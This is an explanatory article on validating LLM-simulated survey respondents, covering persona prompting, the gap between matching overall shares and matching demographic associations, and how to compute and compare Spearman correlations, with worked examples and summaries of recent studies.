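# Validating LLM-simulated survey respondents: demographic correlations and the gap between automated and human raters

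## Simulated survey respondents and what validating them means

A simulated respondent is a large language model (LLM), the type of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that a researcher has prompted to answer a survey as a described person would. The description, called a persona, may include a handful of traits, such as age and education, or several hundred of the person's earlier answers. A thousand such prompts produce a data set in the same row-and-column format as a real survey's. Simulated respondents are also called "synthetic respondents", "synthetic users" and "silicon samples", the last from a 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues.

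Simulated respondents are attractive mostly because they cost less. A survey of people can take months and cost thousands of dollars, while a simulated one takes minutes and costs a few computing charges, according to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026). People have also become hard to reach. Only about 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans will respond to a pollster and complete an interview, according to *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026), a report from Verasight, which itself surveys people.

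Validating a simulation means comparing its answers with those of real people and judging whether they agree closely enough for some purpose. The purpose matters because a simulation can correctly estimate what percentage of a country holds a view and still be wrong about which people hold it.

### From a real person to a simulated answer

Survey questions are either open or closed. Respondents answer an open question in their own words. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI Questionnaire* (2026), for example, asks people to name the first type of AI that comes to mind and gives them a text box with no character limit. A closed question offers a fixed list of answers. The General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes, asks how much confidence people have in those who run banks and offers the choices "a great deal," "only some," and "hardly any."

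Many closed questions use a Likert scale, an ordered set of answers, often five, that runs from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Researchers store the answers as numbers, such as 1 to 5. The numbers show the order of the answers, but the step from "disagree" to "neither" may not be as large as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". This uncertainty affects which statistics suit the data.

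The usual way to simulate an answer is persona prompting. A researcher takes the record of one real person from an existing survey, picks out some traits, writes them as a short profile, adds a question with its answer options, and instructs the model to answer as that person. An invented example:

> Answer the survey item below as a 67-year-old retired woman would. She has a high school diploma and lives in a small town in Ohio.
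>
> Item: "The town should spend more on its public library."
>
> 1 = strongly disagree, 2 = disagree, 3 = neither, 4 = agree, 5 = strongly agree
>
> Reply with one number.

The model might return a 4. The researcher records the 4 in this woman's row and repeats the process until everyone in the sample has a simulated counterpart. For an open-ended question, the last line would ask for a sentence or two, and the row might contain "I'd keep it open later, my granddaughter can't get there before it shuts."

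Published studies that use this method vary in how much detail they give the persona. For their GSS simulations, Chen and colleagues listed seven traits: age, sex, race, highest degree, region, political views and party. One version of their prompt asked for a single answer, and another asked for a probability for every answer option. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026) used far more detailed personas. It simulated each of the 1,271 people who took the 2025 Baltimore Area Survey by putting that person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions into the prompt, then had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answer questions that were new to the 2026 survey.

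A persona does not have to come from a survey participant. Morris and colleagues drew 1,000 demographic profiles from US census data, used statistical models to predict each profile's party, ideology and past vote, and gave the completed profiles to GPT-5.4. An even looser method is to ask a chatbot to make up a voter. Commenting on this method in an interview for Karpas's *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (2026), Yale researcher Claudio Novelli said that models imitate average behaviour well and outliers badly. A digital twin, by contrast, is a simulated respondent built from the record of one real person, sometimes including long interviews. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) argues that the practical version for marketers is a twin built from data that firms already hold, such as loyalty programme records and repeat surveys.

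Prompt details that should not matter can change the answers. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, about 10 percent of the GSS answers from two Claude models changed. Writing the same traits as a sentence instead of a list changed roughly 9 percent. Running an identical prompt twice changed only 1 to 3 percent, so random variation explains little of this. Some output is also unusable, as when Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was asked for probabilities on items from the World Values Survey (WVS), an international survey with many ten-point scales, and the software could not read 85 percent of its replies.

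Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, tested two open models on more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs from the US part of the World Values Survey. Adding a persona did not clearly improve overall agreement with the real answers, and in many cases made it significantly worse.

### Who uses simulated respondents

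Some academics use simulated respondents to pretest a questionnaire before it goes to the public. They look for questions that waste space, either because nearly everyone answers them the same way or because they fail to separate the groups a researcher wants to compare. Bafna and colleagues used their simulated Baltimore residents to rank candidate questions this way, and left the actual estimates to the human survey. Other researchers study attitudes and behaviour directly with simulated people, a practice that Taday Morocho and colleagues call common in computational social science. In experiments, the model reads a description of one experimental condition and predicts how a certain type of person would react. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects*, a review by Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), some scholars would also simulate small minorities or elites whom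 surveys rarely reach, or field questionnaires too long for a human to complete.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) mentions interest from start-ups, polling companies, consulting firms and Fortune 500 companies. Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs tested simulated shoppers against 57 surveys about personal-care products, with 9,300 human respondents (Popular AI, 2026, *Can AI predict what customers will buy?*). Political campaigns can also try messages on simulated focus groups. Novelli would allow this for internal brainstorming but not for a decision such as whether to enter an alliance. In the campaign trade press, Greenwood (2026, *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*) grants such respondents some predictive use but argues that they differ fundamentally from human beings. Actual use still seems modest. Esomar's *AI Trends And Insights* (2026) describes synthetic personas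 as relatively niche, though it draws on replies from only 64 members of that market research association. A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) also found the practice uncommon, and saw serious risks to validity when it is used beyond clearly labelled pretesting, pilots and exploration (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*). Gallup has begun research on the method. Pew publishes only what real people tell it (Courtney Kennedy, its methods chief, in Pew Research Center's *Q&A*). Its own trial of digital twins went poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults (Smith, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*).

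### Four things a validation can test

*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated survey that correctly predicts how many residents support a new data centre. The researcher still does not know whether the simulation has the right residents in favour, or for the right reasons. Validation can test whether a simulation reproduces the overall share, the link between traits and answers, a particular person's answer, or the content of what people write. Success on one of these tests is weak evidence of success on the others.

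The overall share, or marginal distribution, is the proportion of the whole sample that chooses each answer to one question. Most newspaper polls report it, and Chen and colleagues note that it is also the check that studies of simulated respondents report most often. It may be enough for a user who needs only the overall share.

A marketer choosing an audience or a political scientist trying to explain an attitude also needs the demographic association, the statistical link between a trait such as age and the answers to a question. The invented figures below give the share of people who agree that their town should build more cycle lanes. Each age group has 100 members.

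| Age group | Real people | Exaggerated simulation | Flattened simulation | Reversed simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 60% | 90% | 52% | 40% |
| 35–59 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60 and over | 40% | 10% | 48% | 60% |
| Whole sample | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

All three simulations match the real town's marginal distribution exactly, so a council that read only the bottom row could not tell them apart. But none has the right association between age and support for cycle lanes. In the real town, younger people are somewhat keener on the lanes. Exaggeration makes this difference much larger, flattening nearly removes it, and reversal makes older people the keener group.

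Real simulations go wrong in the same way. When asked for probabilities, the models in the study by Chen and colleagues came very close to the overall distribution of GSS answers. But political views explained up to about 67 percent of the variation in simulated confidence in banks, compared with about 1.5 percent among real people. The simulated poll by Morris and colleagues instead understated the differences between parties, because the model pulled both towards an even split. It missed the national figures by 6.6 percentage points on average, but the figures for Democrats by 13.8 points and for Republicans by 11.7. The national error was smaller because the two parties' errors ran in opposite directions and partly cancelled out.

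Predicting one particular person's answer is harder still. Of the 100 youngest people in the table, 60 agree. A simulation could also have 60 of them agreeing but pick the wrong ones, and in the worst case it would be right about only 20 of the 100. Anyone who wants to tailor an offer to a customer, or who sells digital twins as copies of individuals, has to show that the simulation predicts individual answers. This requires linked records, meaning a real and a simulated answer for the same person to the same question, which many study designs do not provide. The Baltimore survey draws a fresh sample every year, so Bafna and colleagues could compare averages and group differences between their simulated 2025 participants and the real 2026 ones, but could not check any one person's answer. Even with linked records, a perfect score would be suspicious, since people sometimes change their answers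 when asked again.

A simulation that got every individual's answers right would also get the shares and associations right. One that is right for only 70 percent of people, for example, may preserve the age pattern or distort it, depending on whether its errors are spread evenly across ages or concentrated among older people.

Unlike closed questions, written answers also have content to validate: the reasons people give, the topics they raise, and how much detail they include. The retired woman in Ohio and her simulated counterpart might give the same 1-to-5 rating when asked about the library, but her written reason might be that it is the only warm place open on a Monday, while the simulated answer says that libraries "foster lifelong learning". Content also has to be checked at more than one level, such as whether the simulated sample mentions opening hours as often as the town does,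 whether older people raise them more than younger ones, and whether a simulated answer resembles what this particular woman wrote.

Some uses depend on other properties. The benchmark by Chidichimo and colleagues has eleven tests, including ones for whether rewording a question changes simulated answers as much as it changes people's, and whether an experiment has the same effect on simulated respondents as on real ones.

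### Comparing numbers and rating text

For closed questions, the natural comparison is with the records of a real survey. The researcher codes the real and simulated answers the same way, calculates the same statistic for each set, and compares the results. To check a demographic association, such as the link between age and agreement with a statement, the researcher measures it separately in each group.

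Survey records can be a misleading test of a model if the results were in its training data, because a recalled poll looks exactly like a good prediction. Recall is more likely when the data are old or the question is well known. Morris and colleagues came within 2.1 points on approval of President Trump, a subject of thousands of published polls, but missed by 12.8 points on a question about awareness of recent events in Venezuela. Bafna and colleagues ruled out recall by registering their predictions on July 8, 2026, before anyone had been asked the new survey questions.

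Written answers can't be subtracted from each other as numbers can, so a human rater or an LLM judge has to read them. A human rater follows written instructions, for instance to score from 1 to 5 how closely each simulated answer matches the real person's. An LLM judge is a language model given the same text and instructions. Either can also sort answers by topic, so the researcher can count topics and compare shares or associations as with any closed question.

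The value of a rating depends on the instructions given to the raters. In one common design, raters see one text by a person and one by a model and guess which is which, and researchers treat the raters' failure to tell them apart as evidence that the simulation is valid. Hullman and colleagues report this reasoning with clear reservations, which are justified because a fluent, believable defence of library spending would pass the test even if the woman on whom the persona was based had always opposed the spending. Replacing the human rater with an LLM judge saves money but adds a second model whose errors need checking. LLMs match or come close to human performance in some labelling tasks, according to Rothschild and colleagues, but their labels can change with the wording of the prompt and the version of the model. AAPOR advises survey researchers not to rely on LLMs alone to evaluate LLMs'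 work.

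## Comparing demographic associations with Spearman correlation

To compare a demographic association in real and simulated survey answers, a researcher needs a single measure of its direction and strength that is comparable across both data sets. A common choice for ordered answers is Spearman's rank correlation coefficient (ρ), which ranges from −1 to 1. For example, ρ between age and agreement with a statement is positive if older people tend to agree more, negative if they tend to agree less, and close to zero if agreement neither rises nor falls with age.

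In the invented cycle-lane survey from the previous section, support in the real town fell from 60 percent in the youngest group to 40 percent in the oldest, which gives a ρ of −0.16 between age group and agreement. ρ is −0.65 in the exaggerated simulation, −0.03 in the flattened one, and +0.16 in the reversed one. A gap of twenty percentage points between young and old would be newsworthy, but the corresponding correlation is small, and many demographic associations in real surveys are no larger.

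### Calculating ρ

ρ is the Pearson correlation of ranks. The Pearson correlation measures how closely two variables follow a straight line. It takes each person's distance from the average on both variables, multiplies the two distances, and adds up the products for the whole sample. It then divides this total by the largest total that variables with the same spread could produce. For ρ, the researcher first replaces every value with its rank, so that the youngest of six people counts as 1 and the oldest as 6, and then does the same calculation.

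When no two people share a value on either variable, a shorter formula gives the same result:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of people, d is the difference between a person's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. If each person's rank is the same on both variables, every d is zero and ρ is 1.

Likert answers never meet this condition in practice, because hundreds of people choose among only five answers. People who give the same answer each get the average of the ranks they jointly occupy, so two people who share second and third place both get 2.5. The short formula doesn't hold when there are ties, so the researcher has to apply the Pearson calculation to the average ranks, as the standard functions in R and Python do.

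Spearman's ρ suits Likert answers because it uses only the order of the options, and the steps between them may be unequal. Recoding "strongly agree" from 5 to 10 would change a Pearson correlation of the raw codes but not ρ. Spearman's ρ also suits traits such as education, where a bachelor's degree ranks above a high school diploma but the distance between them has no natural unit.

However, ρ measures only how consistently answers rise or fall with a demographic variable. Suppose the youngest and oldest residents want a new swimming pool and the middle-aged do not. ρ between age and support could then be near zero despite large differences between age groups, and a simulation with no age differences would match it closely. Comparing the average answers of each age group would reveal the mismatch.

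### A worked example

Six people answer a question on a five-point scale, and a model answers it in the role of each person. The table lists the people from youngest to oldest.

| Age rank | Real answer | Rank of real answer | Simulated answer | Rank of simulated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
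| 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The average rank is 3.5 in every rank column. The youngest person is 2.5 below the average on age and 1 below it on the real answer, which gives a product of 2.5. The six products are 2.5, 3.75, −0.75, −0.5, 3.75 and 1.25, which add up to 10. The squared distances from the average add up to 17.5 for age and 17 for the real answers, so ρ = 10 / √(17.5 × 17) ≈ 0.58.

For the simulated answers, the products add up to 13.5 and so do the squared distances of the answer ranks. This gives ρ = 13.5 / √(17.5 × 13.5) ≈ 0.88, the highest value that three 3s and three 4s can produce. (The short formula would have given 0.59 and 0.89, and the error can be much larger with heavier ties.)

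Measured by ρ, the simulation exaggerates the link between age and the answer, even though the gap between older and younger people is the same in both columns. The three older people average one scale point more than the three younger ones in both the real answers (3.33 against 2.33) and the simulated ones (4 against 3). The simulated ρ is higher because the simulated people within each half all give the same answer. ρ reflects how consistently answers rise with age, so a simulation can raise it just by removing the disagreement among people of similar age.

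The correlation is 0.88 even though the simulated answers use only two of the five scale points and their standard deviation has dropped from about 1.5 to 0.5. A validation therefore has to report the spread of the answers as well as ρ. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), simulated answers to World Values Survey questions kept only about 24 percent of the variance in the human ones. Unusually strong correlations are thus a warning sign, and *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends that evaluators treat a structure "cleaner than human data" as a failure.

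### Traits without an order

Region and religion have no natural order. If a researcher numbered four regions alphabetically, the resulting ρ would be meaningless because it would depend on the numbering. Researchers usually turn each category into its own yes/no variable instead, coded 1 for people who belong to it and 0 for everyone else. The four regions then yield four correlations, one for living in the north, one for living in the south, and so on.

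*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) used this coding for location, job sector and gender in a survey of natural language processing researchers. The survey involved only real people, so it shows how large such correlations are without simulation. Among 327 respondents, the strongest correlation between a demographic category and an opinion was ρ = −0.25, between working in industry and agreeing that private firms have too much influence on the field. Although this correlation is modest, 82 percent of academics agreed, compared with 58 percent of people in industry. Answers such as "question is ill-posed" have no obvious position on an agreement scale, so Michael and colleagues put them in the middle. Leaving them out gave nearly identical results.

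Coding a demographic trait as yes/no limits how high ρ can be. If 10 percent of a sample belongs to a religious minority and no two people give the same answer, ρ cannot exceed about 0.52, even if every member of the minority ranks above everyone else. With an even split, the limit is about 0.87. Real and simulated samples should therefore contain each group in the same proportion. Otherwise ρ can differ between the samples even when the gap between the groups is the same.

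Another option is Cramér's V, which compares the number of people in each combination of trait and answer with the number expected if the two were unrelated. It runs from 0 to 1 and handles a trait with any number of categories at once. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* used it to compare links between survey questions. But V has no sign, so anyone who uses it also has to look at the group percentages to see the direction of an association. In the cycle-lane survey, V is 0.16 for both the real town and the reversed simulation, in which the old and the young have swapped opinions.

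### Comparing two lists of correlations

A survey with ten traits and fifty questions has 500 trait-question pairs. The researcher calculates ρ for each pair, first among the real people and then among their simulated counterparts, using the same coding and survey weights. Three summaries are commonly used to compare the two lists of correlations: the share of pairs with the same sign in both lists, the mean absolute difference between the two values for each pair, and a second ρ, calculated across pairs instead of people, that compares the rank order of the lists. The invented figures below show how much these summaries can conflict.

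| Trait and question | Real people | Simulation A | Simulation B | All zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, library spending | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Education, trust in scientists | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Income, interest in gardening | −0.05 | −0.15 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Age, support for cycle lanes | −0.15 | −0.45 | −0.04 | 0 |
| **Matching signs** | | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | none |
| **Mean absolute difference** | | 0.250 | 0.105 | 0.125 |
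| **ρ between the lists** | | 1.0 | 0.4 | undefined |

Simulation A triples every real correlation, so it gets all the signs and the whole order right but has by far the largest mean absolute difference. Simulation B has the smallest difference because its correlations are all close to zero, but it gets one sign and much of the order wrong. Simulation A is better for finding out which traits matter most, but neither is reliable for finding out how much they matter.

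Counting matching signs ignores the size of the correlations. It also gives a correlation of 0.01 among real respondents, whose sign may be due to sampling error, the same weight as one of 0.40. Random guessing would get about half of the signs right, and a model that always links higher education to more trust would do much better on a questionnaire full of trust items. The mean absolute difference does not show whether the model exaggerates or flattens the correlations. To find out, the researcher has to compare the average absolute correlation in the two lists.

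Spearman's ρ compares only rank order, so it misses any error that affects all pairs alike, such as the tripling in Simulation A. It also depends on how the questions are worded. If the gardening and cycle-lane questions had asked about disagreement, their correlations would change sign in every column. The signs would still match in the same pairs and the mean absolute difference would stay at 0.105, but ρ between the real list and Simulation B would fall from 0.4 to 0.2. Part of a high ρ can come from separating positive correlations from negative ones, even if the simulation does poorly at separating strong correlations from weak ones.

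Lee and Wang (2026) reported all these summaries for three models with downloadable weights in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* They gave each model one person's answers to a psychological questionnaire and had it fill in a different one as that person. They then compared the correlation between the two questionnaires' scores in the simulated data with the correlation in a panel of 2,058 people. Each of their 139 pairs consists of two psychological scales rather than a demographic variable and an opinion, but the comparison works the same way.

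| Model | Matching signs | Mean absolute difference | ρ between the lists | Pearson correlation between the lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 87.1% | 0.276 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 86.3% | 0.316 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.8 (27B) | 82.7% | 0.194 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

Each model does best on at least one measure. Llama has the best rank order but the largest errors, while Qwen has the smallest errors but gets the most signs wrong. Lee and Wang conclude that users can trust the direction of a simulated relationship but should treat its size as approximate. That seems fair for the average pair, though roughly one sign in seven was wrong.

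The choice of summary can also determine which method scores better. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) compared persona prompting with a version of the same small model fine-tuned on Reddit posts by particular groups. For each pair of questions, they correlated the average answers of ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. Persona prompting matched the real survey's pattern of correlations better (0.16 against 0.09), but the fine-tuned model matched their size better, with a typical error of 0.64 against 0.68. Neither was close to the agreement between two random halves of the real survey, which was 0.999 on pattern.

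Instead of averaging, one can judge each pair separately. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) did this in *Necessary for What?* using percentage-point gaps between groups, which also work for unordered traits. They tested only real gaps of at least five points whose 95 percent interval excluded zero. If the simulated gap met the same two conditions, they called the real gap reproduced when the signs matched and reversed when they did not. They counted the other tested gaps as missed. Among these, they identified cases where the simulated gap's 90 percent interval lay entirely within five points of zero, to distinguish simulations with no meaningful gap from those too noisy to judge.

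A researcher could apply the same rule to ρ with a minimum of, say, 0.10, to keep trivial correlations from affecting the result. The rule would still count a simulated gap of sixty points as reproducing a real gap of six, so Wang and colleagues also reported the ratio of the simulated gap to the real one.

### The zero-correlation baseline

The last column of the invented table is a baseline that uses no model and sets the correlation between every trait and every answer to zero. Its mean absolute difference is 0.125, half that of Simulation A. The error for each pair is the size of the real correlation, so the baseline's mean absolute difference is the average strength of the real correlations, which is small for most demographic traits. In the survey of language researchers, the strongest demographic correlation was 0.25, so an estimate of zero would have been off by at most 0.25.

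A mean absolute difference of 0.15 or 0.20 between real and simulated correlations may be little better than assuming that every correlation is zero. Robinson (2026), in *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data*, simulated 2,000 participants in the European Social Survey and compared 171 correlations among 19 variables, including trust, well-being, income and age. When the models generated answers for one person at a time, the mean absolute difference was 0.183 for a Qwen model and 0.187 for a Llama model. The real correlations averaged 0.193 in absolute value, so assuming no relationships would have been almost as accurate. When the models generated answers for ten people at once, the differences rose to 0.278 for Qwen and 0.415 for Llama, much worse than assuming no relationships.

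These simulations still contained some information, since the ten-person answers ranked the correlations much as the real data did, with a ρ of about 0.86 between the lists for both models. Their main fault was that the correlations were too strong, averaging 0.459 for Qwen and 0.596 for Llama. Robinson then shrank all of a model's correlations by a single factor, chosen using the real answers to minimize the error. The mean absolute difference fell to about 0.10 for both models, roughly half the baseline's. This adjustment helps diagnose the error, but a user could not have applied it beforehand because the factor came from the answers under test.

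Shrinking correlations toward zero can also make a simulation look better than it is. In a separate attempt to correct the ten-person answers, Robinson adjusted every correlation individually, then tried one common multiplier instead. The multiplier alone produced 93 to 101 percent of the improvement from the individual adjustments, so nearly all of the gain came from weakening the correlations in general and little came from learning which ones were strong. On an American health survey, the individually adjusted correlations still had larger errors than guessing zero for every correlation.

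The same arithmetic affects comparisons between types of question. Lee and Wang's collection included six pairs of scales that are unrelated in theory, with real correlations between 0.00 and 0.15. Guessing zero for every pair would have missed by at most 0.15, while Gemma and Llama missed by 0.20 and 0.18 on average. Both models had larger errors on the moderately related scales (0.32 and 0.38), so without the zero baseline, a reader might think the models were good at predicting correlations between unrelated scales.

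### How uncertain ρ is

Each real ρ comes from a sample, and another sample would give a somewhat different value. For a rough 95 percent interval, the researcher converts ρ to z = ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) whatever the size of the correlation. With ρ = 0.20 and 200 people, z is 0.203 and its standard error is 0.071. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, then converting back to ρ, gives an interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.33. With 2,000 people, the interval would be about 0.16 to 0.24.

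In the survey of 200 people, a simulated ρ of 0.30 is 50% larger than the real estimate but still well inside the wide interval, so researchers cannot conclude that the simulation overstates the association. A simulated ρ of 0.45 would be too high, and one of 0.02 would be too low. Survey weights and clustered samples usually widen the interval further. For complex surveys, the bootstrap is a safer method. The researcher redraws the sample many times with replacement, recalculates ρ each time, and measures how much it varies. If each simulated respondent copies a particular person, the researcher should keep the two together in every redraw.

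Sampling error also keeps the mean absolute difference above zero. Even a simulation that exactly reproduced every correlation in the population would differ from a survey of 200 people by nearly 0.06 on average, and the expected difference is larger when either sample is small. Lee and Wang simulated only 40 people for each pair of scales. At that size, chance alone would produce an average difference of about 0.12, a good part of the 0.194 they found for Qwen. They also checked how well 40 real people represent the full panel of 2,058. The two lists of human correlations agreed at only 0.81, and using the 40 people as the reference lowered the models' agreement from about 0.7 to between 0.53 and 0.57.

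Having many pairs does not remove this problem. The 500 correlations from one survey share the same respondents, and those for age all share the same ages, so an unlucky sample shifts many of them together. Lee and Wang therefore present their summaries as descriptions and run no significance tests on the 139 pairs. Testing many pairs can also produce false positives. In the survey by Michael and colleagues, any ρ above 0.11 or below −0.11 was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. We would expect about five of every 100 trait-question pairs with no real link to pass that test by chance.

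The p-value of a correlation in simulated data depends on the number of simulated respondents, which a researcher can increase as far as the budget allows. The flattened cycle-lane simulation had a ρ of −0.03, which is far from significant with 300 respondents. With 10,000, the same ρ would have a p-value of about 0.001. That result would show that the model's answers vary slightly with the age in the prompt, but it would add no evidence about the town, because nobody there has answered any more questions. The simulated sample needs to be large enough to make the simulated ρ stable, but beyond that point only more real respondents can make the comparison more precise.

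### When ρ is undefined

Both the Pearson and the Spearman calculation divide by the spread of the answers. If all simulated respondents give the same answer, the spread is zero and the correlation is undefined. The short Spearman formula still gives a misleading result in this case. Applied to average ranks, it returns exactly 0.5 for a constant answer and an untied trait, whatever the sample size.

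*Matching-LLM* (Jiang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) had GPT-4o answer World Values Survey questions as 2,077 Americans and 2,001 Chinese people, then calculated Pearson correlations for 30 pairs of questions in each country. The pairs matched one attitude with another, such as views on bribery and on divorce, and included no demographic traits. Only 19 pairs in the United States and 27 in China had a defined correlation. Every simulated American said that theft is never justifiable, and every one said the same about bribery. A correlation is undefined when either variable is constant. The study had paired seven ethics questions with one another, and 11 of those 21 pairs included theft or bribery, which accounts for all the undefined American correlations.

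Leaving out undefined pairs inflates a simulation's agreement rate. Jiang and colleagues counted a pair as in full agreement when its correlation was statistically significant with the same sign in both the real and the simulated data. In the United States, GPT-4o met this standard for 15 of its 19 defined pairs, or 79 percent. A simple alternative, which reused answers from demographically similar people in an earlier wave of the survey, met it for 23 of 30, or 77 percent. Counting the undefined pairs as failures lowers GPT-4o's rate to 50 percent and erases its apparent lead. Full agreement is also a loose standard. With about 2,000 respondents and the study's 10 percent significance threshold, a correlation of 0.04 is significant, so a real correlation of 0.05 and a simulated one of 0.60 would count as agreeing.

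If all simulated people give the same answer to a question, its correlation with every demographic trait is undefined. A report should give the number of undefined pairs and say how it treated them. Counting them as missed associations makes sense, because there are no group differences when everyone answers alike. For the same reason, the researcher can enter zero for the simulated correlation when calculating the mean absolute difference. Nearly constant answers also need care. If 997 of 1,000 simulated people choose "never" and three choose the next option, ρ is defined but depends entirely on who those three are.

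### Other correlations reported as ρ

Papers on simulated respondents use Spearman's ρ for several largely unrelated quantities, which differ in what is ranked. To measure a demographic association, researchers rank people by a trait and, separately, by an answer. Other studies rank groups, questions, words or texts.

In *HACHIMI*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) generated personas of Chinese schoolchildren and had a model answer questions from a national survey of eighth graders as each persona. They sorted both the real and the simulated pupils into 16 groups by achievement, gender and psychological risk, averaged the answers in each group, and calculated Spearman's ρ across the 16 pairs of averages. It was 0.90 or higher for educational aspirations, about 0.90 for attention from teachers, and about 0.63 for willingness to help others. For parental strictness, the correlations were weak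 or negative.

A ρ of 0.90 across groups means that the simulation puts the groups in nearly the right order, but ρ doesn't measure the distances between them. In the cycle-lane survey, the exaggerated and flattened simulations both have a ρ of 1 with the real town across the three age groups, because support falls from young to old in all three data sets. Across people, as shown earlier, the correlations in those data sets are −0.65, −0.03 and −0.16. *HACHIMI* also reports Pearson correlations to measure agreement in the groups' absolute averages, but a Pearson correlation stays the same if every simulated average is a point too high or every gap is three times too wide.

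These correlations are imprecise because they are calculated from only a few group averages. If the 16 groups were independent cases, a ρ of 0.63 would have a confidence interval from about 0.2 to almost 0.9. *KnowSim* (2026), which compares simulated and human users of AI assistants across 18 averages, found a ρ of 0.45 on one measure, with a p-value of 0.061. The same ρ across 327 people would be very strong evidence of an association.

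When each person has both a real and a simulated answer, researchers can rank people by each and calculate ρ between the two rankings, as *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) does for belief in misinformation. This tests how well a model predicts individuals, and the values tend to be much lower than those from comparing lists of correlations. For Lee and Wang's three models, the average correlation between people's real and simulated scores was between 0.15 and 0.21, even though the real and simulated lists of correlations agreed at about 0.7.

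*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) shows that its models gave the typical answer for each type of person, which is enough to produce group differences but is often wrong for the individual. The simulated answers correlated at 0.59 (Gemini) and 0.55 (GPT-5-mini) with a statistical estimate of the average answer for people of the same description, while real people's answers correlated with that estimate at only 0.44. The simulated answers correlated at just 0.28 (Gemini) and 0.26 (GPT-5-mini) with the answers of the particular people they stood for.

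ρ can also measure consistency. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) calculates it between repeated runs of the same simulated respondents, and a model that gave the same wrong answers every time would get a perfect 1. Further from surveys, Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, ranked English words by how familiar people and models rated them. The ρ was 0.8, and 0.9 after further training on human ratings. No respondent's age or education enters that figure. The same is true of a ρ across the average answers to different questions, which can be high merely because everyone finds theft worse than divorce, and of a ρ between the scores that an LLM judge and a human rater give to the same texts.

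## What tests of demographic associations have found

The first encouraging results came from a 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues. They used GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, to simulate the votes of participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of US voters, in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. The simulated votes correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 with the participants' own, according to *AI-generated survey data*, an online review of this research.

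These figures are tetrachoric correlations, which assume that each vote reflects a hidden leaning towards one candidate and estimate how closely those leanings agree. They are therefore higher than correlations between the votes themselves. In an evenly divided electorate, a tetrachoric correlation of 0.90 means that simulated and real votes match for about 86 percent of people, which corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.71.

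Argyle and colleagues also checked whether GPT-3 reproduced the links between variables. Cramér's V differed from its value in the human survey data by only 0.026 on average, although V would not show whether an association was reversed. Presidential votes are also an easy test, since most Americans who identify with a party vote for its candidate. Political independents, whose votes are harder to guess, were the most difficult group to simulate. Argyle and colleagues wanted researchers to validate the method separately in each subject area.

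In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT 3.5 answer as ANES participants and rate their feelings towards social and political groups. The average ratings came close to the real ones. But when they used regression to estimate how ratings differ with one trait among otherwise similar people, 48 percent of the coefficients differed significantly from those based on real responses, and 32 percent of those that differed (about 15 percent of the total) had the wrong sign, according to *AI-generated survey data*.

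### Associations that are too strong

Chen and colleagues used ten questions and data from 14,704 people in the 2016–2024 rounds of the General Social Survey, and 16 questions and data from 91,774 people in 63 countries in the World Values Survey. They applied the same procedure to both surveys, simulating about 100 of these people per question with Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a small and a large Llama model.

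Their main measure is η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups. To calculate it, a researcher replaces each person's answer with their group's average, then divides the variance of these averages by the variance of the original answers. η² is 0 if all groups have the same average, and 1 if everyone within a group gives the same answer but the answers differ between groups. Like V, it works for unordered traits and has no sign. For an ordered trait, η² is never smaller than the squared Pearson correlation, so the correlation can be at most 0.12 when η² is 1.5 percent and 0.82 when it is 67 percent.

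Simulated answers have varied more with political views and education than real people's answers do. Among real people, the share with "a great deal" of confidence in banks ranges only from 13 to 24 percent across seven political categories, a weaker association than in the most extreme simulation. Political views explained about 10 percent of the real variation in attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 percent of the simulated variation. Opinions on whether the government or individuals should provide for people's needs differed by less than 5 percentage points between education levels in the World Values Survey, but by 74 points in the answers from Sonnet 4.6.

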